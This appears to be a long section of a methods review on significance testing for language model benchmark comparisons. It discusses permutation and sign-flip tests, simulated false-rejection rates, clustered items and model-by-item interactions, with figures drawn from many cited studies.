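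Estimating a separate difficulty for every item makes the bound especially weak. Their general calculation requires the number of auxiliary observations to greatly exceed $n$ times the number of unknown parameters. A benchmark with $n$ items has $n$ difficulties, and $m$ reference models supply $nm$ answers, so $m$ must greatly exceed $n$. If success rates are near one half, the limit on the excess is about $\tfrac12\sqrt{n/m}$. With the 102 reference models that Hofmann and colleagues used, this limit reaches 1 at about 400 items.

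The test can still be useful. If the 102 models answer independently and their errors are unrelated to which items went to A, the actual rate for a plain gap is only slightly above 5 percent. The danger is systematic errors, which arise, for example, if B's items are harder for recent models than for the older models that supplied the estimates. An analyst cannot tell from the bound which situation applies.

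It is easier to make the test exact when the weights come from how items were assigned to the models. The null hypothesis of Berrett and colleagues treats scores and labels symmetrically, so the analyst can permute the labels and weight each assignment by its probability. Suppose a service independently sends each easy request to A with probability 0.2 and each hard one with probability 0.8, and sends the rest to B. If each model received one of two requests, one easy and one hard, the odds are 16 to 1 that A received the hard one. The service's engineers know these probabilities, so the test doesn't require estimating how difficult any request is.

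### When earlier answers choose the next item

An adaptive test chooses each item based on earlier answers. Hofmann and colleagues' Fluid Benchmarking estimates a language model's ability after each answer, then picks the unused item with the greatest *Fisher information*, a measure of how much an answer would increase the precision of the estimate. For an item that the model solves with probability $p$, the information is $a_i^2\,p(1-p)$, so the method prefers items that have high discrimination $a_i$ and that the model has about an even chance of solving. With a fiftieth as many MMLU questions as random sampling, it predicted rankings on another benchmark better and gave less variable scores.

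Raw accuracy is a poor measure of ability under such a scheme, because a strong model and a weak one may each solve about half of their items. Ability estimates are comparable, but a permutation test of them must use only arrangements that the selection rule could produce. For example, a rule might start with a medium item, then give a hard one after a right answer and an easy one after a wrong answer. Suppose A solves the medium item and fails the hard one. If the test moves A's right answer to the hard item, the hard item now follows a wrong answer, which the rule never allows. The correct weight for that arrangement is therefore zero, although the Rasch weights would give it a positive probability.

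If right and wrong answers always lead to different next items, the list of items reveals every answer except the last. With one session per model, the test could exchange only the two final answers, so it would have almost no power. Swapping whole sessions would again require several sessions per model.

Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, prove that correct permutation weights exist for any joint density, including designs in which earlier data determine the next observation. In general, calculating the weights requires the full density and a sum over every ordering, which they call exceedingly impractical. The calculation becomes manageable for some designs with known selection probabilities. If a benchmark chose items partly at random, an analyst could multiply each arrangement's weight by the probability of selecting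 the observed items given the answers in that arrangement.

A paired adaptive test needs no weights. The evaluator gives every selected item to both models and chooses the next item using only their combined score on each earlier item, which stays the same if the two models' scores are swapped. If each model answers every item in a fresh context, the sign-flip test is exact for the item-level null, whatever the item difficulties and discriminations are. The paired design loses some precision when the models differ greatly in ability, because no single item suits both.

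## Simulations: how often each test rejects a true null

To estimate a test's false rejection rate, a researcher generates thousands of datasets in which the null is true, runs the test on each one and calculates the share of rejections. For the sign-flip test under the item-level null, Hoeffding's proof already shows that this rate is at most 5 percent at the 5 percent level. Simulations are more useful for tests that rely on a normal approximation, and for the average null with few items, where most of the theorems hold only in large samples.

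The faults a simulation can reveal depend on how the researcher made the null true. If the two models are interchangeable on every item, the simulation cannot expose a test that rejects at the wrong rate only when the models' strengths differ. The estimated rejection rates are also noisy. When the true rate is 5 percent, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points with 2,000 simulated datasets and about 1.5 with 200.

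### Symmetric score differences

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), a paper on evaluating machine translation, compares the sign-flip test with the paired z-test. The z-test divides the mean difference by its estimated standard error and compares the result with a threshold from the normal distribution. The simulation draws score differences from a normal distribution centred on zero or from heavier-tailed Student's t distributions. It uses 20 to 200 items, 10,000 datasets per setting and one-sided tests at the 5 percent level.

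The sign-flip test's rejection rate was very close to 5 percent in every setting, as the proof requires. The z-test's highest rate was 5.9 percent. With 20 normally distributed differences, theory gives 5.8 percent rather than 5 because the z-test does not account for the error in its variance estimate.

The z-test did much worse in a "prediction-powered" comparison, which supplements a few items scored by people with 800 scored only by an automatic metric. With 20 human-scored items, the false rejection rates were:

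| Correlation of human and metric differences | Distribution | z-test | z-test given the true variances | Sign-flip test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | t, 3 degrees of freedom | 8.8% | 4.3% | 5.1% |
| 0.3 | t, 10 degrees of freedom | 6.9% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| 0.3 | normal | 7.2% | 5.2% | 4.9% |
| 0.7 | t, 3 degrees of freedom | 12.3% | 4.1% | 4.9% |
| 0.7 | t, 10 degrees of freedom | 11.4% | 5.2% | 5.0% |
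| 0.7 | normal | 10.4% | 4.8% | 4.8% |

Most of the excess rejections disappear when the z-test uses the true variances and covariance, so the main problem is estimating them from 20 items. The sign-flip test re-estimates its tuning parameter after every flip, which seems to protect it from excess rejections.

Hoeffding's proof does not quite cover this version of the sign-flip test, which subtracts the metric's average difference before flipping and estimates that average from the same data. The program does this because an automatic metric may favour one system even when people rate the two equally. In the simulation, the rejection rate stayed near 5 percent with the subtraction, but the test became too conservative without it.

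All these differences are symmetric by construction. According to the paper, this is because the sign-flip test assumes symmetry, and real data rarely satisfy the null since real systems almost always differ a little. The results therefore don't show how the tests behave on skewed scores, as in the earlier example where A usually wins by 0.1 but occasionally loses by 0.9.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns against relying on the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal threshold, when a language model benchmark has fewer than a few hundred items. With right/wrong scores, the sample size that matters for a paired test is the number of discordant items, so a benchmark of 300 questions is still a small sample if two similar models disagree on only eight of them. The rejection rates for right/wrong scores can be calculated without simulation.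 The normal version of McNemar's test rejects 12.5 percent of true nulls with four discordant items, 7.0 percent with eight and 2.1 percent with ten. The exact version rejects 0, 0.8 and 2.1 percent.

### Equal models on questions of unequal difficulty

Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. The models' expected scores varied from question to question, with a correlation of 0.5 between any two models. Over 2,000 datasets, the chance of at least one false rejection was:

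| Method | At least one false rejection |
|---|---|
| Six paired z-tests, each at the 5% level | 19.2% |
| Six paired z-tests with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the level by six | 4.2% |
| One repeated-measures analysis of variance | 5.2% |

Six independent tests at the 5 percent level would falsely reject at least one null 26.5 percent of the time. These six tests are correlated, because a model that scores high by chance tends to beat all three others. Large-sample theory for four equally variable models gives a rate of about 20 percent. The excess over 5 percent therefore comes from testing six pairs, not from the unequal questions.

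The simulation did not include a permutation test. An evaluator could shuffle all four models' scores within each question and use the largest gap between any two models as the statistic. By Hoeffding's proof, that test is exact for the hypothesis that all four models are interchangeable on every question.

Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, found similar rates with right/wrong scores. They simulated six equal models on 2,365 items, where each item was equally hard for every model, in two settings, one with no solved examples in the prompt and one with two. Their method puts an interval around the gap between every pair of models in each setting. All the intervals share one threshold, set so that the chance of finding any false difference on the benchmark is about 5 percent. The method found at least one false difference in 5.1 percent of 1,000 simulated benchmarks. A pooled version,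 which averages the two settings before testing, did so in 4.3 percent.

### Shuffling labels within real items

Li and Ni also made null data from real answers. They scored 15 open language models on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and 11 of them on three other benchmarks, using 2,365 items from each benchmark. For each item, they randomly reassigned the models' complete sets of scores to the model names. They did this 200 times for each benchmark and counted how often their intervals showed at least one false difference.

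| Benchmark | Pairs of models | Copies with a false difference |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 105 | 6.5% |
| HellaSwag | 55 | 6.0% |
| MMLU | 55 | 7.0% |
| OpenBookQA | 55 | 5.0% |

That is 49 of 800 copies. A true rate of 5 percent would give about 40, with a standard deviation of 6, so the result is consistent with the nominal level, though the true rate could be slightly higher.

The scheme keeps the real items and their mix of difficulty, and it creates the item-level null whatever the original models were like. If one model was good at algebra and another at geometry, shuffling gives each label an equal chance of either model's score on every item, which removes the interaction. It also makes the differences symmetric. If an analyst repeatedly shuffled one of the ten-item benchmarks on which A won every item by 0.1, and ran the sign-flip test on each copy, the test would reject 2.1 percent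 of the time, compared with 35 percent in the population that produced the benchmark.

Shuffling can also hide a test's conservatism. In the earlier benchmark with 100 easy and 100 hard items, it would raise the sign-flip test's rejection rate from about 2.9 percent to nearly 5 percent.

Separate shuffles also break any link between items. A test that rejects too often on linked items, because it flips questions from the same passage separately, would therefore still reject about 5 percent of the time on the shuffled data.

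The scheme is a fair check of Li and Ni's intervals, because they rely on a normal approximation that might have failed even under the item-level null. It would be a poor check of a sign-flip test, because the shuffled data meet the conditions of Hoeffding's proof by construction. A rejection rate above 5 percent by more than counting noise could only mean a mistake in the program.

### A model compared with itself

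A null can also hold without shuffling if the two "models" are the same model. Li and Ni had run every model with 16 prompt configurations in each setting, combining four wordings of the instructions with four orders of the answer options. They split the 16 randomly into halves and tested whether the model did better on one half than the other.

The pooled method rejected the true null in 18.7 percent of 9,600 splits. It used the strict threshold meant for testing all the model pairs in a benchmark, at which a well-calibrated test would have rejected in roughly one split in a thousand. The version that tests the two prompt settings separately, and rejects only if both results agree, did so in 3.6 percent of splits.

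A new wording can shift a model's answers on many items in the same direction, and adding items doesn't average that shift away. False winners were more common for models whose accuracy varied more across configurations. The pooled method looked sound in the simulation because the simulated null had no such shifts.

Li and Ni present the split as a stress test that their guarantee doesn't cover. Their models answer deterministically, so a gap between the halves may be a real effect of those prompts. Reporting that gap is an error only if it is taken as a claim about the model. A sign-flip test would have the same problem, since with 2,365 items its threshold is almost the same as the z-test's. Giving both models the same prompts removes shifts that affect them equally, but a wording that confuses only one model still lowers that model's score.

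### Equal averages on newly drawn items

Researchers who evaluate search engines faced the problem of finding a true null much earlier. Their items are search topics, and a system gets a graded score for how well it ranks documents on each topic. Older studies split a set of 50 topics in two and checked whether a test gave the same result on both halves. Urbano, Lima and Hanjalic (2019), in *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval*, objected that disagreement between halves is not a false rejection rate, because nobody knows whether the null is true for real systems, and a test can be wrong on both halves.

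They instead fitted a statistical model to the joint scores of real pairs of systems and drew new topics from it, so they knew the true means. The null hypothesis was that the two systems' mean scores are equal. They used sets of 25, 50 and 100 topics and five scoring measures, and computed more than 500 million p-values. Each permutation test used a million random sign patterns, so a two-sided p-value of 0.05 has a simulation error of about 0.0003.

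The t-test and the sign-flip test kept their false-positive rates at the nominal level across measures, topic set sizes and significance levels. They behaved almost identically, as expected, because both rank sign patterns in the same order. Urbano and colleagues recommend the t-test for its simplicity, and the permutation test for statistics other than the mean.

The bootstrap-shift test produced too many small p-values, though larger samples mostly corrected this. The test shifts the observed differences so that their mean is zero, then resamples them. The spread of the observed differences around their own mean slightly understates the true spread, and the test does not account for the error in that estimate. With 25 normally distributed differences, it should reject a true null about 6.7 percent of the time. The sign-flip test uses the spread around zero, which raises its threshold for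 rejection when the observed mean is large.

Urbano and colleagues also advise against the sign test, which counts only how many topics each system won, and the Wilcoxon test, which replaces the differences with their ranks. Neither tests equality of means. In the example where A usually wins by 0.1, the sign test rejects equality on more than 99.9 percent of 30-item benchmarks, compared with 19 percent for the sign-flip test. This criticism doesn't apply to right/wrong scores, for which the sign test and the sign-flip test are the same.

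This is the most useful of these simulations for the average null. Its topics are random draws from a population, and in that case the sign-flip test's rejection rate tends to 5 percent as the number of items grows. This theoretical result does not specify how many items are enough, but the simulation suggests that 25 can be for scores like those of search systems, which are presumably much less skewed than the scores in the example.

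The results do not apply to a fixed list of items, where stable differences between the models make the sign-flip test conservative. Parapar and colleagues instead simulate new system outputs for the same topics. Urbano and colleagues reject this approach because researchers want to generalize to new topics, but it is closer to the right one for an evaluator who cares only about the listed items.

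### Equal averages with unequal spread

Wu and Ding simulate unpaired designs, in which each unit (here, a benchmark item) receives one treatment (a model) at random. In one simulation with three models, the first model's item scores are normal draws, and the second and third models' scores on each item are two and three times the first's. The scores are centred so that all three averages are exactly zero, which makes the average null true and the item-level null false. The other simulation has four treatments in a two-by-two design, with spreads of 3, 1, 1 and 3, and tests whether either factor matters on average.

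They gave each treatment 5, 20 or 40 units, drew 10,000 random assignments and ran each permutation test with 2,500 shuffles. The tests used either the ordinary F statistic, which pools the variances of all the treatments, or a studentized statistic, which estimates each variance separately.

Wu and Ding report the p-values as histograms. With 5 units per treatment, these were far from the large-sample pattern. With 20 they were close to it, and 40 changed little. The F statistic gave too many very small p-values at every sample size. The limiting distributions that they derive imply these rejection rates:

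| Design | Statistic | At the 5% level | At the 1% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three treatments | F | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| Three treatments | Studentized | 3.4% | 0.6% |
| Four treatments | F | 7.3% | 2.5% |
| Four treatments | Studentized | 5.0% | 1.0% |

With three treatments, the F statistic's excess rejections of a true null are negligible at the 5 percent level and noticeable only at stricter levels. They would therefore affect an analyst who tightens the level to correct for many comparisons more than one who makes a single comparison.

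Comparisons of two models mostly avoid this failure. Wu and Ding prove that with two equally large groups, the plain difference in means avoids it in large samples, even if the spreads differ. With one right/wrong outcome per item, equal averages imply equal spreads, so the F statistic also avoids it when testing whether several models have the same average. The simulation deliberately uses scores that can have equal averages but different spreads.

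Wu and Ding repeated both designs with two strata, shuffling labels only within each stratum. The second stratum copies the first but adds one point to every score, as if its items were easier. The histograms closely resembled those from the unstratified designs, which agrees with the theory that restricted shuffling removes a difference in difficulty between strata. The design doesn't cover two harder cases, where the models' relative strengths change between strata or where difficulty within a stratum is correlated with which model answered.

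### Clusters and sequences

In a separate simulation with 30 datasets per setting, Mandujano Reyes generated one model's right/wrong answers on 250 clusters of questions and compared two standard errors for its average score. The naive standard error treats all questions as independent, while Miller's clustered standard error allows for correlation within clusters.

| Questions per cluster | Share of underlying variance between clusters | Clustered error divided by naive error | Range over datasets |
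|---|---|---|---|
| 8–16 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.24–1.50 |
| 8–16 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.46–1.73 |
| 8–24 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 1.91–2.40 |

Mandujano Reyes reports no rejection rates for these data. If the clustered standard error is right, a test at the 5 percent level that uses the naive standard error to check whether the model's accuracy equals some fixed value would reject about 16, 22 and 35 percent of true nulls. These rates do not apply to a paired comparison, because any difficulty that the two models share cancels out.

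None of these simulations lets one answer affect the next, so they do not test the results on item order. A simple calculation suggests what such a simulation should find. Suppose two models are equally good overall, but whichever wins one discordant item has a 60 percent chance of winning the next. Over many discordant items, the variance of the lead is 1.5 times the variance under separate sign flips, so the test rejects about 11 percent of true nulls. If the chance is 75 percent, the variance triples and the rate rises to 26 percent. Simulating null data by shuffling labels within each item would not reveal this increase, because shuffling breaks up the runs of wins.

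## Item-level data: how far real benchmarks depart from the assumptions

Item-level results from real benchmarks can show how strongly results from the same passage or repository are correlated, how much the gap between two models varies from item to item, and whether scores depend on when a model answered. Because nobody knows whether the null is true for two real models, how often a test errs can't be calculated from these measurements alone, without further assumptions about the null and about how the items were chosen.

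### Questions that share a source

Miller published the first prominent measurements of clustering in language model benchmarks. With Anthropic models, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one on DROP, 1.88 times on MGSM and 1.10 times on RACE-H. MGSM contains 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and RACE-H has 3,498 reading questions about 1,045 passages. If all clusters within each benchmark were the same size, these ratios would imply correlations of about 0.5 between questions on the same DROP passage, 0.3 between translations of the same MGSM problem and 0.1 between questions on the same RACE-H passage.

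Templates can produce much stronger clustering. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small mathematics model on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of each school problem from a template. The correlation between variants was 0.74 to 0.84, depending on the difficulty level. Qiu then repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems from the full pool. The model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. With ten templates, a nominal 95 percent interval that ignored the templates contained the model's score on the full pool, which Qiu treated as the true score, in only 51 percent of draws.

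Code repositories produce much weaker clustering. Qiu analysed 129 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks from 12 repositories. The median correlation between tasks from the same repository was 0.034. It fell to 0.012 after Qiu removed the effect of task difficulty, estimated from the other submissions' success rates.

That fall matters for comparing models because all these correlations are among one system's scores, and shared difficulty cancels in paired differences. *Who Gets Named* (2026) studied which people language models name in their answers. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so 2,400 answers carried about as much information as 407 independent ones, and the study widened the margins of error on its comparisons between prompts to match. For comparisons between models, it instead shuffled outcomes within each prompt 20,000 times,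 since every model had answered every prompt.

### Correlation between paired differences

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, measured the correlation between paired differences on MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. The data came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models, and covered the nine pairs of adjacently ranked models in the top ten.

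The median correlation within a subject was 0.001, and the highest was 0.036. Even such small values can matter, because the average subject has 859 questions. A correlation of 0.001 nearly doubles the variance of the lead. If subjects were random draws, a test that flips each question separately would then reject a true average null about 15 percent of the time instead of 5. Three of the nine pairs show the range of effects:

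| Ranks compared | Lead (points) | Correlation within subjects | Variance multiplied by | p, questions independent | p, subjects as clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 6.61 | 0.036 | 31.5 | < 0.00001 | 0.008 |
| 5 and 6 | 1.88 | 0.0067 | 6.7 | 0.00005 | 0.12 |
| 8 and 9 | 0.86 | 0.0010 | 1.9 | 0.007 | 0.05 |

The p-values follow from Kotawala's figures by the normal approximation. With only 14 subjects, those in the last column are somewhat too small.

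Kotawala's summary uses a stricter standard than significance. A pair of models counts as *resolved* if the benchmark is large enough to detect a true lead of the observed size 80 percent of the time at the 5 percent level. This requires a lead of at least 2.80 standard errors, compared with 1.96 for significance. Four of the nine pairs were unresolved when Kotawala treated questions as independent, and six were unresolved when questions were clustered by subject. The fourth and fifth models became unresolved under clustering, although the difference between them remained significant.

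On an older version of the leaderboard, Kotawala compared five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks, and 11 of the 40 pairs were unresolved. These were all seven pairs within two points and four of the ten pairs two to five points apart. Every pair with a larger gap was resolved. One close pair, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, differed by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions. McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.049 with the normal approximation and 0.054 in its exact form. The higher-ranked model in an unresolved pair may well be the better one.

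Clustering also affects the top rankings in *DiagnosticIQ*, a benchmark about repairing industrial equipment. De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) generated its 6,690 questions from 118 expert rules and estimated an effective sample size of about 130. When they resampled questions individually, Claude Opus 4.6 had a higher rating than GPT-5.4, and the two 95 percent intervals did not overlap. However, tests at the level of rules could not distinguish the top three models.

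### Clusters or strata

Whether to treat groups as clusters or as strata depends on what the evaluator wants to generalize to, not on how high the correlation within groups is. An evaluator who wants to generalize to new subjects would treat the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro as clusters, while one interested only in these 14 would treat them as strata. Kotawala presents the subject clustering as a sensitivity check.

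Kotawala also grouped the questions into four difficulty levels by the ten models' average accuracy. The median correlation rose to 0.019 and all nine pairs became unresolved. This is weak evidence about the ranking, because the difficulty levels are not a random sample. The grouping itself also creates part of the correlation. Two models can hardly differ on questions that nearly all ten models solve or nearly all fail, so any lead has to come from the levels in between. Random groups gave a correlation near zero and left only the original four pairs unresolved.

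Qiu tried both treatments on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems in 35 combinations of subject and difficulty. The correlation within a combination was 0.40. When each draw took all the problems from 12 combinations chosen at random, the standard deviation of the score was 2.87 times as large as when the mix stayed fixed. With a fixed mix, ordinary intervals contained the true score 99 percent of the time.

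### Equal averages, unequal items

Two models can have almost the same score and still succeed on very different items. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results of 1,348 models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. A version of Phi-3-mini solved 3,253 items and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved 3,239. The two were discordant on 2,158 items, with only Phi right on 1,086 and only DeepSeek right on 1,072, which gives a sign-flip p-value of 0.78.

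The p-value is not evidence against equal averages, but the models are plainly not interchangeable. Phi solved 92 percent of the 250 items on adjective order, and DeepSeek solved 56 percent. On the 250 items on geometric shapes, Phi solved 22 percent and DeepSeek 56 percent. The gap on adjective order is nearly eight standard errors or more, regardless of how the two models' correct answers overlap.

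A more extreme case is Web of Lies, a task with yes/no answers. The model BgGPT was right on all 122 items whose answer is "Yes" and wrong on all 128 whose answer is "No". Hebrew-Gemma had the opposite record. The two models differ on every item, yet their scores are 49 and 51 percent, and the sign-flip test gives a p-value of 0.75.

Luo and colleagues picked these pairs as illustrations, so the pairs alone do not show how common the pattern is. They also fitted a statistical model to the whole dataset. It extends the Rasch model by giving every language model $m$ and every item $i$ a position on a two-dimensional map:

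$$\log\frac{p_{mi}}{1-p_{mi}} = \theta_m + \beta_i - \lVert z_m - w_i\rVert .$$

Here $p_{mi}$ is the probability that language model $m$ answers item $i$ correctly, $\theta_m$ is the model's overall performance, and $\beta_i$ is the item's easiness. The last term is the distance between the model's position $z_m$ and the item's position $w_i$. A model does better on items near it than on equally easy items farther away, so the distances represent the model-by-item interaction.

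To test whether the interaction was real, Luo and colleagues hid about a tenth of the results of 100 models and predicted them. Their baseline already gave each model a separate strength for every combination of task and correct answer. Adding the map improved the predictions in all ten trials and lowered the average log loss (a penalty for giving low probability to what happened) from 0.354 to 0.332. Stratifying by task would therefore leave some of the interaction in place.

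Successive versions of one model also differ on individual items. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, gave 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions to two versions of Qwen and two of Llama, ten times each. Qwen's accuracy rose from 44.9 to 47.7 percent between versions 2.5 and 3. By Cacioli's criterion, the newer version did better on 306 questions and worse on 254. The median shift among these 560 questions was nine of the ten answers.

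Cacioli's criterion for reliable change is lenient. It uses a single standard error for all questions and counts a shift of as few as two answers out of ten. A question that both versions solve half the time would meet that threshold by chance about half the time. However, chance cannot explain the typical shift of nine answers. The evidence for Llama is less clear. Its accuracy rose by 1.6 points between versions 3 and 3.1, but the paper reports 321 improvements and 270 deteriorations in one place, a total of 591, and 426 changed questions in another.

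Cacioli also swapped the version labels at random as a check. Qwen's 306 improvements exceeded the 95th percentile of the shuffled counts, which was 299, but its 254 deteriorations did not. A swap turns an improvement into a deterioration of the same size, so the check can only test whether one direction is more common than the other. Tossing a fair coin for each of the 560 changes gives the same 95th percentile. The result therefore doesn't show that the deteriorations are noise.

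The changes depended strongly on difficulty. Of the 454 questions that the older Llama solved at most 20 percent of the time, the newer version did better on 163 and worse on none. Of the 187 that the older version solved at least 80 percent of the time, the newer one did worse on 105 and better on none. Much of this was inevitable because the questions were grouped by the older version's scores, and a score near zero can hardly fall. The results by subject are better evidence of an interaction. Llama 3.1 got worse at physics and better at economics, law and psychology, while Qwen 3 got worse at law and better at the other three.

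With an interaction this large, it matters whether the 2,000 questions are treated as a random sample from a pool or as the only questions of interest. The 652 Qwen questions that were not always right or always wrong in both versions had an average shift of 0.67. With shifts this large, the 2.8-point gain is about three standard errors if the questions are a random sample. If only these questions matter, the only uncertainty is from randomness in the answers, and the gain is at least nine standard errors. A sign-flip test on the per-question means uses the larger standard error in both cases.

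### Changes over time

Many evaluators reach models through a provider's servers, where performance may change without notice. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) describes a way to check whether a service delivers the reasoning effort a customer bought. With the setup unchanged, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy over four dates ranged from 0.71 to 0.87 at low effort and from 0.89 to 0.97 at high effort. The gap between the two settings ranged from 0.07 to 0.26. The check sends both requests of a pair at the same time so that they run under the same conditions.

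*GardenBench* (2026) tested models daily from 17 to 31 August 2026. Scores varied enough to change the ranking from day to day, and those of two DeepSeek V4 models varied most. Sampling noise can reorder models with similar scores, so a change in rank does not prove that a model changed.

The same doubt applies to reports of daily and weekly cycles. For *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) sent one physics problem to a fixed version of GPT-4o ten times every three hours for almost three months. They found no long-run trend, but attributed 20 percent of the variance in the ten-answer averages to six periodic components, which together swing by 14 points.

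The evidence for these cycles is weaker than it appears. Single answers had a standard deviation of 26 points, so an average of ten has a standard error of about 8. Over 693 time points, the strongest wave produced by noise of that size would typically have an amplitude of about 1.6 points. The six reported waves have amplitudes of 1.4 to 1.7 points. Noise alone would usually produce only one or two waves that large, so a real cycle remains plausible. But the data come from a single problem, so they cannot show that a whole benchmark score follows the same cycle.

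*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) found that timing had very little effect. The hour of day explained less than 0.11 percent of the variance within questions for every model, and the day of the week less than 0.04 percent. If the variance within a question is about 0.1, scores could still vary by hour with a standard deviation of up to about one point, which would matter only for models with very close scores. The analysis covers only hours and weekdays, so it does not rule out changes from one date to another like those in Gemini 3 Flash.

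### Item order and answer options

Studies of timing do not show whether one answer affects the next. The chatbot study provides some indirect evidence, because its accuracy on questions sent as fresh single-turn requests was close to that in its main chatbot runs. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) applies a method from research on opinion polls, where an earlier question can change the answers to a later one. Neither approach tests an agent that works through many tasks in one context, which is the case that most threatens a paired test.

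The order and labels of the options *within* a question are a separate issue from the order of the questions. Luo and colleagues changed the option labels on 2,399 questions but kept the options' wording and order. Across 18 models, the new answer was the same option as before 57 percent of the time and the same label 19 percent of the time. Sensitivity to option order or labels can change a question's score without making that score depend on earlier questions.

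A preference for certain labels can still produce an interaction. Two Mistral models solved 109 and 113 of 250 questions about humorous changes to names. One was about 30 percentage points more accurate when the correct answer was A, and the other was about 35 points more accurate when it was C. A test set with more A answers would have favoured the model that was more accurate on A.

Wording can have a similar effect. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, compared the original wording of eight tasks with many rewordings, using seven models. In 38 of the 56 model-task combinations, accuracy was systematically higher or lower on the original wording than on the rewordings, by up to 15 points, and the direction varied between models.

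### 23,061 questions or 15 benchmarks

Many papers compare models on several benchmarks at once, and the result can depend on whether the unit is a question or a benchmark. *When Should LLMs Reason?* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares step-by-step reasoning on every question with a router that decides, for each question, whether the model should reason step by step or answer directly. These are two ways to run one model, but the statistics are the same as for two models.

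For Llama 3.2 3B, the router lowered accuracy by 1.32 points over all 23,061 questions, with a bootstrap p-value of 0.001. Xia and colleagues also averaged the differences for the 15 benchmarks and flipped the sign of each benchmark's difference as a whole. The average loss was then 0.88 points and the p-value 0.13. They did the same for three other models:

| Model | Change over all questions | Average change over benchmarks | p, flipping benchmarks |
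|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −1.3 | −0.9 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −3.0 | −2.4 | 0.014 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3 4B | −3.9 | −4.0 | < 0.001 |

All four changes over the pooled questions had p-values of 0.01 or less.

The bootstrap tests whether the loss would persist with new questions from the same 15 benchmarks, in roughly the same proportions, so its result is enough for someone who cares only about those benchmarks. A claim about reasoning tasks in general requires flipping whole benchmarks, like the family-level flips in FDE-Bench, which tests whether the loss would persist on other benchmarks of a similar kind.

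For Llama 3.2 3B, the weights matter as well as the units, because pooling gives large benchmarks more influence and the router's losses tended to be larger on them. The p-values imply a standard error of about 0.4 points for the pooled change and 0.6 for the benchmark average. If the average loss over benchmarks had also been 1.32 points and its standard error had stayed the same, its p-value would have been about 0.02.

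Even the benchmark-level test may assume too much independence. Two of the 15 benchmarks are the easy and challenge parts of the science test ARC, and two more come from the logic test ContextHub. Flipping each of these pairs together would leave 13 units.

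## Practice: what published comparisons and software do

Most benchmark papers report scores without any statistics. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a review of more than 400 published benchmark papers, of which only 16 percent reported any. Chandrahas cites two surveys of language research. Dror and colleagues found in 2018 that papers in two leading venues routinely ignored or misapplied significance tests, and Card and colleagues found in 2020 that many standard test sets are too small to detect the differences papers claim.

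Leaving out the statistics is sometimes defensible. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), a review of papers that use language models to screen research literature, found seven that reported variances or confidence intervals. It also argues that an evaluator who has the true label and prediction for every abstract has a complete population, so there is no sampling error to estimate. This is right if the evaluator only wants to know which model did better in that run, but it no longer holds if the answers vary between runs or the evaluator wants to know which model screens better in general.

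A count of papers that report any statistics doesn't show how many used a test that fits their design. Whether a test fits depends mostly on the unit whose labels it swaps.

### Narratives, words and grading decisions

*Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026) uses McNemar's test to compare Gemini and Grok on 546 patient narratives. Only Gemini was right on 17 narratives and only Grok on 6, which gives a p-value of 0.035, or 0.10 after correcting for the paper's four comparisons. If the narratives come from unrelated patients, it is appropriate to swap the model labels separately for each narrative. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026), which evaluates metrics for radiology reports, gives the standard reason for pairing: it controls for the difficulty of each example. Pairing does do this, but it does not remove dependence between examples.

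*MameLoshnLM* also says that pairing controls for item difficulty, but it pairs the models' results on single words. In one task, the models had to turn inflected Yiddish words into their dictionary forms, on 7,499 words in 929 sentences. The stated null is the usual one for McNemar's test, that a fair coin toss decides which model is right on each discordant word (a word that only one model gets right). On past participles, only the Yiddish model was right in 110 cases, and only Llama 3.1 8B was right in two.

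The tosses must also be independent, but they may not be. Each model answered for a whole sentence at once, so one formatting error could spoil its answers for several words. The sentence is therefore the safe unit, even for someone interested only in these 929 sentences.

The same words also recur across sentences. The test on the definite article covers 291 occurrences of only three forms, which appear 137, 79 and 75 times. The Yiddish model won 55 discordant words and lost 18, for a p-value of about 0.00002. If each model tends to treat a given form the same way every time, these results are not independent. A test that flipped whole forms could not produce a two-sided p-value below 0.25 with only three forms.

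The result for participles is much safer than the one for the article. Correlation within sentences would have to multiply the variance of the participle lead by 27 to make the lead insignificant, and the average sentence has only eight words. For the article, a factor of 4.9 would be enough.

In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared two versions of an AI grader for chemistry exams, one with five worked examples in its prompt and one with none. Of 819 grading decisions, adding the examples corrected 54 and introduced errors in 32. McNemar's test on the decisions would give a p-value of about 0.023, but they chose not to test and call the gain descriptive because each student response contributes several decisions.

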